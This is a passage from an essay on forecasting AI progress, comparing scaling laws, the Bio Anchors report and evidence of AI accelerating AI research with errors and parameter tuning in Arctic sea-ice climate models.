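L is the average error when a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited text. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28, so ten times as much text cuts the third term by nearly half.

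The computing power needed for training, C, is roughly proportional to N × D. Developers with a fixed budget therefore have to choose between a larger model and more text. At the lowest possible error, moving a little of the budget from one to the other no longer helps, which gives

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

With Hoffmann's values, a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model about 2.8 times larger on about 3.5 times as much text.

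By the formula that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had published two years earlier in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the same developer should instead make the model more than five times larger and use less than twice as much text. Google DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, was typical of the large models of that period. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar amount of computing power to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens of text, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla did better because limited size and limited text together add less to its error (about 0.08 and 0.16) than to Gopher's (about 0.05 and 0.25).

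Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning rate, which sets how much a model's parameters change at each step. Developers usually reduce it gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had not matched this schedule to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and traced it to other choices. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the model's last layer, used an unsuitable warm-up period at the start of training, and not adjusted the optimiser's settings to the size of the model. After correcting these, Porian and colleagues closely matched Hoffmann's result and found that careful reduction of the learning rate wasn't essential.

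The revised constants are uncertain too. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed Hoffmann's data from the published charts and estimated b at 0.37 instead of 0.28. With that value, a nearly even split between model size and text would be best.

Like the simple melt pond scheme, the Kaplan formula worked well under the conditions its makers had checked but became inaccurate beyond them. Both also led to underestimates of change. A forecaster who assumed that developers would follow Kaplan's advice would have underestimated what a given amount of compute could achieve. The correction came much faster in AI because Hoffmann and colleagues could train a large model and look at the result, whereas climate modellers have to wait decades for a warmer Arctic.

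### What a pretraining law omits

Scaling laws of this kind describe pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They hold the training method fixed, although developers keep improving it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, four years of better algorithms have the same effect as 64 times as much computing power. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, so including algorithmic progress in a forecast accounts for a missing process but adds a large uncertainty.

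After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics processor time on finding a formula for this stage. An S-shaped curve fitted best:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

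R is the score after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the starting score, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues used the formula to predict the scores of runs of up to 100,000 processor hours. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only let the model approach it sooner. If a developer found a method with a higher ceiling, the old forecast would be too low, as a climate projection can be when the model leaves out a process.

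Developers can also let a model reason for longer when it answers a question. Pretraining laws cannot represent this, because L measures the error on a single token, not the outcome of a long chain of reasoning. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a model on just 1,000 worked examples. Making it continue whenever it was about to stop raised its score on a mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, although the gains levelled off after several extensions. But in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues constructed tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate, such as simple counting problems with distracting details.

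Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared reinforcement learning with reasoning at use, using charts OpenAI published for its early reasoning models. Ord estimated that a gain requiring 100 times as much reasoning at use would require about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The charts cover only a few models and benchmarks, and developers have since changed their methods.

A forecast based on pretraining alone therefore has a structural error that no new values of A, B, a and b would remove. The omissions would usually make the forecast too low, as the missing ice processes probably did. Trends in time horizons, by contrast, include the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because the tested models had already benefited from both. But the trends do not show how much each contributed or how long each can keep contributing.

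### AI that helps to build AI

AI models write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them, which may help those companies build better models sooner. This loop is the closest counterpart in AI to the ice-albedo feedback. Scaling laws leave it out because they take computing power and text as inputs supplied by the forecaster.

An extrapolation can hold even when a feedback is at work. September sea ice declined almost linearly with cumulative emissions for four decades, and the albedo feedback operated throughout. If a feedback's strength stays constant, the slope of the fitted line already includes its effect. The extrapolation fails when the feedback becomes stronger or weaker after the fitted period. For AI forecasts, whether AI's contribution to AI research is growing therefore matters more than whether AI contributes at all.

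METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and that help from AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check only part of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

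In October 2026, Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own work. It saw no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

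The two companies or the measures may differ. METR looked at well-specified tasks, where AI agents can check their own work and one would expect the largest gains. Google DeepMind's index may cover other abilities. AI may also have contributed even though the index held steady, because its help could have offset a slowdown elsewhere, for example if new ideas had become harder to find. Kavukcuoglu's remark, which came without a published measurement, is hard to reconcile with the October report unless the situation changed quickly or the two statements refer to different things.

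Bitz's formula gives a rough idea of what METR's estimate would mean. If AI's help had doubled the pace of progress, G would be 2 and f would be 0.5, more than twice the value for ice thickness. METR attributed only most of the acceleration to AI, which lowers f, but developers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, which raises it. The same error in f changes the gain more when f is large. An error of 0.1 either way puts the gain between 1.1 and 1.4 when f is 0.21, but between 1.7 and 2.5 when f is 0.5.

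The calculation is only an illustration, because Bitz could rerun the same model with the feedback turned off, whereas METR had to compare two periods in which much else changed. Bitz's f also describes an ice pack that reaches a new equilibrium, but AI progress has no such equilibrium.

### What would damp the loop

The growth-thickness feedback becomes stronger as the ice thins, which keeps the albedo feedback from causing runaway ice loss. A similar feedback may restrain AI research if each advance makes the next one harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

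A simple model shows how strong the brake would have to be. Suppose that the efficiency of AI software, S, depends on cumulative research effort, I, as S = I^r, and that AI does all the research, so that effort per year is proportional to S. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but the effort available per year has doubled, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). If r is 1.25, each successive doubling takes 13% less time, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

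The model assumes that more AI researchers produce proportionally more research. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that is scarce, adding researchers will achieve little. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. It analyses the data in two ways, and the data do not settle which is right. In one version, labour and computing power are substitutes, so the loop could continue on a fixed stock of chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are complements, so a shortage of chips would hold the loop back.

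People can also slow the loop, as long as they have to direct or check the work. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute in October 2026. This brake weakens as AI models improve, and companies can decide to review less. The brake on sea ice loss doesn't weaken in this way, because thin ice will always conduct heat faster than thick ice.

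## Driver errors that hide response errors

When a climate model leaves out a process, its ice usually responds too weakly or too strongly to warming. Researchers can easily overlook such an error if the model also warms at the wrong speed, because the rate of ice loss is the product of two numbers:

ice loss per decade = ice loss per degree of warming × degrees of warming per decade

Sensitivity is the ice lost per degree of warming, and the speed of the driver is the warming per decade. A model with half the real sensitivity and twice the real warming loses ice at the right rate, so its forecast for a given year may be accurate. But its estimate of how much ice would survive 2°C of global warming will be far too high.

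### The right ice loss with too much warming

In *Sea ice trends in climate models*, Rosenblum and Eisenman checked both numbers in 118 CMIP5 runs from 40 models for 1979 to 2013, using yearly averages of ice extent rather than September values. In 13 of the runs, the ice shrank at least as fast as in the real Arctic. Fitting a bell curve to all the trends gave a 12% chance of such a fast loss. On that evidence, the observed loss was unusual but possible. Several earlier studies had concluded that natural variability could explain why it exceeded the average simulation.

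Rosenblum and Eisenman plotted each run's ice trend against its global temperature trend. Every run with a realistic ice loss warmed about 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast as the real planet, so it lost only about half to 70% as much ice per degree of warming as the real Arctic. The runs with realistic warming all lost at least 30% too little ice.

To estimate how much ice each run would have lost with the right amount of warming, they calculated what they call the effective sea ice trend:

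effective ice trend = (simulated ice trend ÷ simulated warming trend) × observed warming trend

Suppose the real Arctic loses 0.6 million square kilometres of ice per decade while the planet warms by 0.2°C per decade. A model that loses the same amount of ice but warms by 0.3°C per decade matches reality perfectly if we compare only ice loss. But the model loses 2 million square kilometres per degree of warming (0.6 ÷ 0.3), while the real Arctic loses 3 million (0.6 ÷ 0.2). If the model had warmed by only 0.2°C per decade, it would have lost 0.4 million square kilometres of ice per decade (2 × 0.2), a third too little.

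After this correction, none of the 118 runs lost ice as fast as the real Arctic. The average loss fell by more than 35%. The spread of the runs also narrowed by about 40%, partly because scaling all the trends down shrinks the differences between them. With a new bell curve, the estimated chance of matching the observations fell from 12% to 0.02%.

The 0.02% depends on the shape of the curve's far tail, where there are no runs to confirm it. The same calculation with ice area instead of extent went from 22% to 0.15%, which is several times higher than 0.02% but still tiny. Rosenblum and Eisenman also tried a method that needs no rescaling. They divided CMIP5 simulations of 1900 to 2100 into 13,354 overlapping 35-year periods and picked out the 1,232 in which the planet warmed about as fast as it did between 1979 and 2013. The ice shrank as fast as observed in only one. The two methods agree,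 though the overlapping periods share most of their years and so amount to far fewer than 1,232 independent tests.

Both methods treat a model's sensitivity as constant, which is only roughly true. An earlier study by Winton found that, in one model, a degree of natural warming melted somewhat more ice than a degree of greenhouse warming. The temperature record may also be inaccurate, because thermometers are sparse near the poles and in parts of Africa. If the planet warmed more than the record shows, the real ice is less sensitive than it appears. Using a second temperature record did not change the conclusion.

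The end date matters more. The period ends a year after the record low of 2012, so it misses most of the slowdown in ice loss. The planet kept warming during the slowdown, so the observed loss per degree must be smaller over a longer record. The models' shortfall would also be smaller, though it is unclear by how much.

Antarctic sea ice provides a further check because it expanded slightly over the same years. Runs that warmed faster tended to be more accurate for the Arctic and less accurate for the Antarctic. Three runs had realistic ice trends in both hemispheres, but all three overestimated global warming by at least 40%. Comparing several quantities that depend on the same driver makes errors in the driver easier to detect.

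### How volcanoes improved the ice trend

Rosenblum and Eisenman (2016), in *Faster Arctic Sea Ice Retreat in CMIP5 than in CMIP3*, traced much of CMIP5's faster ice loss to volcanic eruptions. All CMIP5 models included them, but only about half of the CMIP3 models did.

El Chichón erupted in 1982 and Pinatubo in 1991, both in the first half of the 1979 to 2013 period. Particles from a large eruption cool the planet for two or three years, and the climate then takes about a decade to recover. A cool spell near the start of a period makes the fitted warming trend steeper. Climate models exaggerate the cooling, so their warming trends came out too steep, which made their ice shrink faster.

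Some CMIP3 models included volcanic eruptions and others did not, so the two groups can be compared. The eight models with eruptions warmed by an average of 0.25°C per decade and lost 0.49 million square kilometres of September ice per decade. The 11 models without eruptions warmed by 0.18°C and lost 0.23 million. So the CMIP3 models with eruptions lost ice about as fast as the CMIP5 average. Including the eruptions was an improvement because they really happened, but it made the models' warming less accurate and their ice trend more accurate.

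Volcanoes probably don't explain the whole difference between the two CMIP3 groups. With a constant sensitivity, raising the warming from 0.18°C to 0.25°C would increase the ice loss from 0.23 to about 0.32 million square kilometres per decade, not to 0.49 million. Either the relationship isn't strictly proportional or the groups differ in other ways. CCSM3 and HadGEM1, the two models closest to the satellite record in the 2007 comparison, both include eruptions. Rosenblum and Eisenman tested whether eruptions alter the sensitivity by comparing 1979 to 2013 with periods far from any major eruption, using only models that included eruptions. The relationship between warming and ice loss looked the same, which suggests that eruptions change the warming but not the sensitivity.

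After correction for the excess warming, CMIP5 was slightly closer to the observations than CMIP3, especially in September, but both generations were still far off. The size of the gap depends on the estimate of the real sensitivity. Rosenblum and Eisenman put it at 5.67 million square kilometres of September ice lost per degree of warming, while the CMIP3 models that included eruptions averaged about 2 million, by the figures above. Mahlstein and Knutti's earlier estimate was only 2.62 million, which would remove most of the shortfall.

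### Measuring ice loss against emissions

Choosing a driver that is the same in every simulation removes errors in the driver. Diebold and Rudebusch did this by regressing ice on cumulative CO2 emissions, which were the same for all the CMIP5 models in their comparison. In single runs of 37 CMIP5 models, the slopes centred on a loss of about 2 square metres of September ice per tonne. The observed slope was 2.9, and 32 of the 37 models had a weaker one. Only two models, CNRM-CM5 and HadGEM2-CC, came close to the observations in both the slope and the average amount of ice.

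Twelve of the models had several runs each, and each model's runs clustered together, so natural variability explains little of the difference between the models and the real Arctic. Diebold and Rudebusch also matched six CMIP5 models with their CMIP6 successors. Four of the successors still lost too little ice per tonne, and two lost too much. The median shortfall grew slightly, from 0.87 to 0.98 square metres per tonne.

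Emissions do not fully solve the problem, however, because the loss per tonne is itself a product:

ice loss per tonne = ice loss per degree × degrees of warming per tonne

A model that warms too much per tonne of CO2 and loses too little ice per degree of warming can still lose the right amount of ice per tonne. This would explain why, in the comparison by Notz and colleagues, far more CMIP6 models had a realistic ice loss per tonne than per degree. In the CMIP5 models, any excess warming was too small to make up for the weak response of the ice, so they still lost too little ice per tonne.

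Researchers often correct climate projections, for example by subtracting the model's average error over a past period. Diebold and Rudebusch tested such corrections on CMIP6 models. In ten runs of one German model, the correction brought the average amount of ice to the right level but left the slope of the trend about as wrong as before. Shifting an AI trend line up or down until it passes through the newest model is the same kind of correction. It fixes the starting point but leaves the forecast rate of progress unchanged.

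### The same split for AI

AI progress can be split in the same way:

yearly gain = gain per tenfold of effective compute × tenfolds per year

The number of tenfolds per year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Growth of 10 times a year is one tenfold per year, and growth of 3 times is about half a tenfold. Effective compute is the product of spending, hardware performance per dollar, the length of training runs and the efficiency of algorithms. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which shows how much each input contributes.

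A forecaster who expects half as many tenfold increases in effective compute each year as really occur, and twice the real gain from each, will predict the right yearly gain. The forecast would fail once a shortage of chips or money slowed the growth in compute, because the forecaster would expect too large a slowdown in yearly gains. A forecaster who made the opposite errors would expect too small a slowdown.

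Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report, written in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is a good test case because it forecast the driver and the response separately. It estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the economy. For the response, Cotra estimated how much computation this would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew, so she took a weighted average of estimates based on biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs and the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. For the driver, she forecast how fast spending would grow and how fast hardware and algorithms would improve. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the model produced a 46% chance that the computing power would be affordable by 2050. Cotra's own median date was 2050.

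In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander wrote that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, although most of the Bio Anchors report's premises had held up. He wrote that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### What happened to the inputs

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost at least $20 million in 2020 and $1 billion in 2025, an increase of about 2.2 times a year. After that, spending would double every 2.5 years. In 2022, after a fall in technology shares, Cotra thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was somewhat less likely. In 2023 Hadshar noted that the most expensive known run had cost less than $100 million. Using later data, Alexander nevertheless judged Cotra's assumed growth in spending fairly accurate.

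Cotra also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, so that a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much each year. This was also close. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of how AI training will scale, puts the improvement at 1.4 times a year. The starting price in the 2020 report was too high, because newer chips were already two to three times as powerful and large companies paid less than the public rental price. Cotra corrected this in 2022.

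The report did not account for training runs getting longer. With that included, raw compute (computing power before adjusting for better algorithms) grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. Alexander takes this figure from John Crox, who used data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra's inputs imply a factor of about 2.9 a year up to 2025.

The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, an improvement of about 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure is 200% a year, which means the computation needed fell to a third each year.

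Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who retrained leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a landmark model of 2012. The best 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can directly optimise for a narrow task with a clear benchmark but not for a broad ability that no model has yet. Cotra said that this part of the report had received the least research.

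Even without that adjustment, the Hernandez and Brown figure is an improvement of only about 70% a year. Alexander attributes the difference to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 image model was an easy task with few improvements left to find, whereas frontier models still had plenty of room to improve.

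### Which error moved the date

A simplified version of the model shows how much each error mattered. Alexander describes the distance from the 2020 frontier to human-level AI as about 12 tenfold increases in effective compute. With Cotra's inputs, the model covers this distance around 2051, close to the report's result. The table shows the date the model gives if one or both inputs grow at the observed pace, either until 2025 or until the distance is covered. Cotra's assumptions apply everywhere else.

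| Input growing at the observed pace | Until 2025 only | Throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2051 | 2051 |
| Raw compute (3.6 times a year) | 2049 | 2038 |
| Algorithms (3 times a year) | 2046 | 2035 |
| Both | 2044 | 2032 |

The algorithm error moves the date further in both columns. But most of the change comes from assuming that the fast growth will continue. Correcting the record up to 2025 brings the date forward by seven years, and extending the observed pace brings it forward by another 12. That extension is a new forecast of the driver, and it could be wrong too. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, raw compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year if spending stopped rising. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

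Crox did a fuller version of this calculation, similar to the effective sea ice trend. Tom Davidson published an extended version of Cotra's model in 2023, with a median date of 2043. According to Alexander, Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Crox also raised the estimate of how much research AI could already automate. That is a change to the response side, so the growth rates do not account for the whole shift.

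Errors can also offset each other within the driver. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, expected the computation needed for an image-recognition task to halve every 1.6 years. That was faster than Cotra's assumption and closer to Epoch AI's estimate of about nine months, though the questions were not quite the same. But they expected spending on the largest runs to double only every 8.4 years, and their forecast of $35 million for the largest run by 2024 was already too low in 2023. Their better estimate of one input did not produce a better forecast, as Cotra's model gave a median date of about 2090 with their inputs.

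*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out early on that the report used single numbers, not ranges, for growth rates. The report's spread of possible dates therefore reflected uncertainty about how much computation was needed, but hid uncertainty about how fast computing power and algorithms would improve. This is partly why the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate.

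### Whether the response was right

The retrospective evidence concerns the driver. The response remains untested because nobody has yet trained a transformative AI, by Cotra's definition, and measured the computation it took. Alexander notes that removing the strangest biological estimates barely changes the result, because the very high and very low ones cancel out. The central estimate could still be wrong, since all the estimates came from the same kind of reasoning.

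*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the required computation was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It also attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the computation a model uses to reason when answering a question. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. If GPT-5 still improved as much as earlier generations did, the response must have changed, with each unit of training compute producing a larger gain. A commenter on the essay replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so test-time compute cannot keep replacing larger training runs.

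Forecasters could also treat test-time compute as part of the driver, by adding it to the computing power that developers use. They would then expect progress to depend on how much more computing power developers and users are willing to use for each answer. If they instead treat longer reasoning as a one-off change in the response, they would expect progress to return to a slower pace.

The corrected model's response could still be wrong even though its date matches current opinion. People who now expect human-level AI around 2030 have seen the same growth in computing power, and some of them have used this model. If transformative AI arrives around 2050, Cotra's date will have been right even though the driver was wrong, and the AI will have needed far more effective compute than Cotra estimated. Similarly, 13 climate runs matched the ice loss with too much warming.

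### One record, several explanations

Climate researchers can tell driver errors from response errors because they measure temperature and emissions independently of the ice. AI forecasters can estimate spending and raw compute independently of model performance, but they infer algorithmic improvement by comparing how much computation older and newer models need to reach the same performance.

A simple formula shows the difficulty:

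P = k × log₁₀(C × A)

P is a measure of capability, C is raw compute, A is the efficiency of algorithms relative to some starting year, and k is the gain per tenfold of effective compute. Forecasters can measure P and C. For almost any value of k they choose, some value of A makes the formula fit exactly. A forecast can therefore fit the past perfectly and still have both k and A wrong.

For example, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of raw training compute, and finds that models trained with ten times the compute complete tasks about five times as long. If raw compute grows 3.6-fold a year, time horizons grow about 2.4-fold a year and double roughly every nine months. The table divides this growth in three ways, and its last column shows what each division would imply if raw compute growth slowed to 1.4-fold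 a year while algorithms kept improving as before.

| Assumed improvement in algorithms | Gain in time horizon per tenfold of effective compute | Doubling time now | Doubling time after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 9 months | 36 months |
| 2 times a year | 2.8 times | 9 months | 18 months |
| 3 times a year | 2.4 times | 9 months | 16 months |

All three rows fit the past equally well, but after the slowdown the doubling time in the first row is more than twice that in the third. The numbers are only illustrative, and time horizons have since doubled faster than every nine months. A comment on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* explains why the relationship was unlikely to last. Once developers use as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the slope will probably change, so a trend that mixes older models with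 those of 2025 is of little use for predicting later ones.

Experiments can partly separate k from A. Researchers can vary only the computing power, as they do when fitting a scaling law, or retrain old and new designs to the same level of performance, as Hernandez and Brown did. But these experiments usually measure the error on a training task or the score on a single benchmark, not the length of tasks a model can complete. And if algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, no single value of A applies to all abilities.

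The measured improvement also reflects more than better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of developing a model of a given capability falls to about a third each year, and attributes this to better data as well as new training techniques. Anything that raises performance without adding training compute is counted in A unless researchers account for it separately. If a developer trains a model on text that resembles the benchmark, the model's score rises, and the calculation counts this as progress in algorithms even if the model is no better at anything else. This is like estimating global warming from the amount of sea ice that melted and then using that warming to explain the melting.

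## Tuning to the past record

Climate modellers create some cancelling errors themselves when they tune a coupled model, adjusting uncertain parameters until its output matches chosen observations. If the simulated clouds let too much sunlight into the Arctic, for example, modellers can make the ice more reflective. The model then has the right amount of ice, but both its clouds and its ice reflectivity are wrong.

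### Why climate models need tuning

If a simulated planet absorbs more energy than it emits, it warms until the two balance, even with constant greenhouse gases. The real Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. In one French climate model, an error of 1 watt per square metre, or about half a percent, changes the global temperature by about 1°C, nearly as much as humans have warmed the planet so far.

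Early coupled models had such large imbalances that they soon drifted away from the real climate. Modellers stopped the drift by adding or removing heat and fresh water at the sea surface, which they called flux correction. They have largely given this up and now mostly adjust cloud parameters, because clouds strongly affect the energy balance and observations barely constrain many of these parameters.

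*Tuning the climate of a global model* (Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues, 2012) documents how modellers tuned the coupled model of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. Science of Doom's blog post *Models On and Off the Catwalk Part Four* (2014) quotes the account at length. The modellers first weakened the drag of mountains on the wind, which improved the winds and made the pattern of Arctic ice far more realistic. Next they doubled the rate at which water in convective clouds turns to rain, to bring the outgoing infrared radiation closer to satellite measurements. The model was now too warm, so they made low clouds more reflective. Finally, they raised a parameter for the geometry of freezing ice from 1/2 to 2/3, which increased the Arctic ice volume from 18,000 to 22,000 cubic kilometres. The previous version of the model had used 4/5.

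Because modelers tune the ice last, its parameters have to make up for any errors that remain in the simulated air and ocean. Those errors can be large. CMIP3 and CMIP5 models generally reproduced the 20th century's warming of about 0.7°C, but the absolute temperatures of the coldest and warmest models differed by almost 3°C. This difference usually doesn't appear in charts of warming, which show only the change from a baseline, but it matters for ice because ice melts at a fixed temperature.

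### Adjusting the amount of ice

Modellers at the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace (IPSL) in Paris spent more than three years tuning their CMIP6 model, producing 15 versions. Summer Arctic ice was an explicit target, along with tropical sea temperatures and the strength of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. The summer ice disappeared in the seventh and eighth versions because the Arctic air was too warm in winter, so too little ice grew to survive the melt season.

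To compensate, the modellers raised the albedo of melting bare ice from 0.53 to 0.58. They also made the snow on the ice conduct heat better, so that more heat escaped in winter and more ice froze underneath. They took both parameters to the largest values they considered acceptable. These changes, together with a change to mountain drag that reduced the flow of heat into the Arctic, added 1.5 to 2 million square kilometres of summer ice. The finished model still had 1 to 2 million square kilometres too little, even though the modellers had accepted slightly too cold tropics to keep more ice.

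After tuning, the model had more summer ice at a given global temperature, but it still lost about the same area for each degree of warming. Similarly, when Diebold and Rudebusch tested corrections to climate projections, the corrections improved the average but did not change the slope.

The American model CESM2 also had too little late-summer ice, because its ice was too thin. Some of its runs had ice-free summers as early as 2010. *Less surface sea ice melt in the CESM2 improves Arctic sea ice* describes how Jennifer Kay and colleagues changed two parameters. They reduced the size of dry snow grains from 187.5 to 125 micrometres, since finer snow reflects more light. They also raised the temperature at which the snow starts to darken from −1.5°C to −1.0°C. Both new values were within the uncertainty of field measurements.

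Four runs with the new values matched the September extent of 1979 to 2020 better than any of 50 runs with the old ones. The first ice-free September came between 2041 and 2057, compared with 2007 to 2045 with the old values. Climate outside the polar regions barely changed. But the 20-year trends in September extent were mostly indistinguishable between the two versions, and both were broadly consistent with observations. The trends alone therefore gave little reason to prefer one version, although the two versions' ice-free dates hardly overlapped. Neither version reproduced the observed trends in the Antarctic.

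Roach, Tett and colleagues left the choice of values to an algorithm. In *Automated parameter tuning applied to sea ice in a global climate model* (2018), they applied it to HadCM3, an older British coupled model with simple sea ice. The algorithm reduced the error F, where

F² = Σ (sᵢ − oᵢ)²

and s and o are the simulated and observed ice extents at the yearly maximum and minimum in each hemisphere, averaged over the 1980s. It nudged each of four parameters in turn, estimated from the results which combined change would reduce F fastest, and tried three step sizes in that direction. Then it repeated the process from the best run.

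After four rounds, the error F had fallen from 5.3 to 0.5 million square kilometres. Roach and colleagues then started a fresh run in 1940 with the tuned values, and its error for the same decade was about 2 million, much lower than the original model's but four times what the algorithm had reached. They attributed the difference to the longer time the fresh run had to adjust. An algorithm that keeps whichever run is closest to the target also tends to keep some runs that are close by chance.

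The September trend also improved, although nobody had tuned the model to match it. Between 1980 and 2014, the original model lost 5.2% of its minimum extent per decade and the tuned model lost 9.1%, compared with an observed loss of 9.8%. This is better evidence than the match to the 1980s, but the tuned figure comes from a single run, while the original figure is an average of four. Natural variability alone can change the trend substantially, as seen in the CCSM3 runs in the 2007 comparison.

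Other results got worse or stayed wrong. To reduce total winter extent, the algorithm had lowered the maximum ice concentration in Arctic cells from 99.5% to 97%, but satellite data show higher concentrations over much of the central Arctic. The number of northern grid cells that differed significantly from the March observations therefore rose from 373 to 491. In the Antarctic, the simulated winter maximum shrank by 1.8% per decade, while the observed maximum grew by 2.5%. No single parameter change reproduced the shape of the Antarctic ice edge, which suggests a structural error.

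### Tuning how fast a model warms

Modellers can also tune the warming that drives ice loss. In 2013, the Hamburg group corrected programming errors in its atmosphere model and found that the corrected version was far too sensitive to CO2, according to Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*. Its equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2, was about 7°C, up from 3.5°C in the previous version, which already warmed more than the real planet. Low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, vanished too quickly as the model warmed.

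Measuring this sensitivity in a coupled model takes weeks or months, too long for repeated tuning. The group instead ran the atmosphere alone, once with normal sea temperatures and once with the sea 4°C warmer, and calculated

λ = ΔN / ΔT

where ΔN is the change in the planet's energy balance and ΔT is the warming. The weaker this feedback, the further a planet must warm before its energy balances again, so halving λ doubles the climate sensitivity. The two runs could finish overnight. Over many such tests, the most effective control was the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the air around them.

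The modellers aimed for a climate sensitivity of about 3°C and ended with 2.8°C. The average of 100 runs then followed the observed warming very closely. They also adjusted the share of ice in cold clouds. More cloud ice lowered the climate sensitivity, but icy clouds reflect less sunlight, so it was also harder to maintain enough Arctic sea ice in the model.

They could in principle have kept the 7°C and offset it with stronger cooling from aerosols. Mauritsen and Roeckner tested this in a much simpler model with two layers of heat storage. With everything else unchanged, 7°C produced about 0.5°C too much warming. Raising the peak aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre corrected the total warming, but left the simulated planet too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. The pair of errors could therefore be detected by checking the warming over time, but not from the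 total alone. The two versions would also diverge in future, because greenhouse gases keep accumulating while aerosol cooling probably will not grow. Mauritsen and Roeckner therefore call a reasonable match with past warming a necessary but insufficient test.

Modelling centres differ in whether they tune to 20th-century warming. Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 centres for a 2017 review, and 35% called this warming an important target while 30% said they did not consider it at all. The IPSL group did not consider it, and most runs of its model warm more than the planet did. Modellers know the record even if they don't deliberately tune to it. Mauritsen and colleagues wrote in 2012 that a model unable to reproduce the century's warming would probably not be published, so the match "has effectively lost its purpose as a model quality measure".

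### What a match is worth

A match between a model and the data is evidence that the model is sound only if a flawed model would have been less likely to match. Suppose that, without tuning, a sound model has an 80% chance of simulating the right amount of ice and a flawed one has a 20% chance. A match then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by four. If modellers adjust every model until it matches, both chances are close to 100% and a match barely changes the odds.

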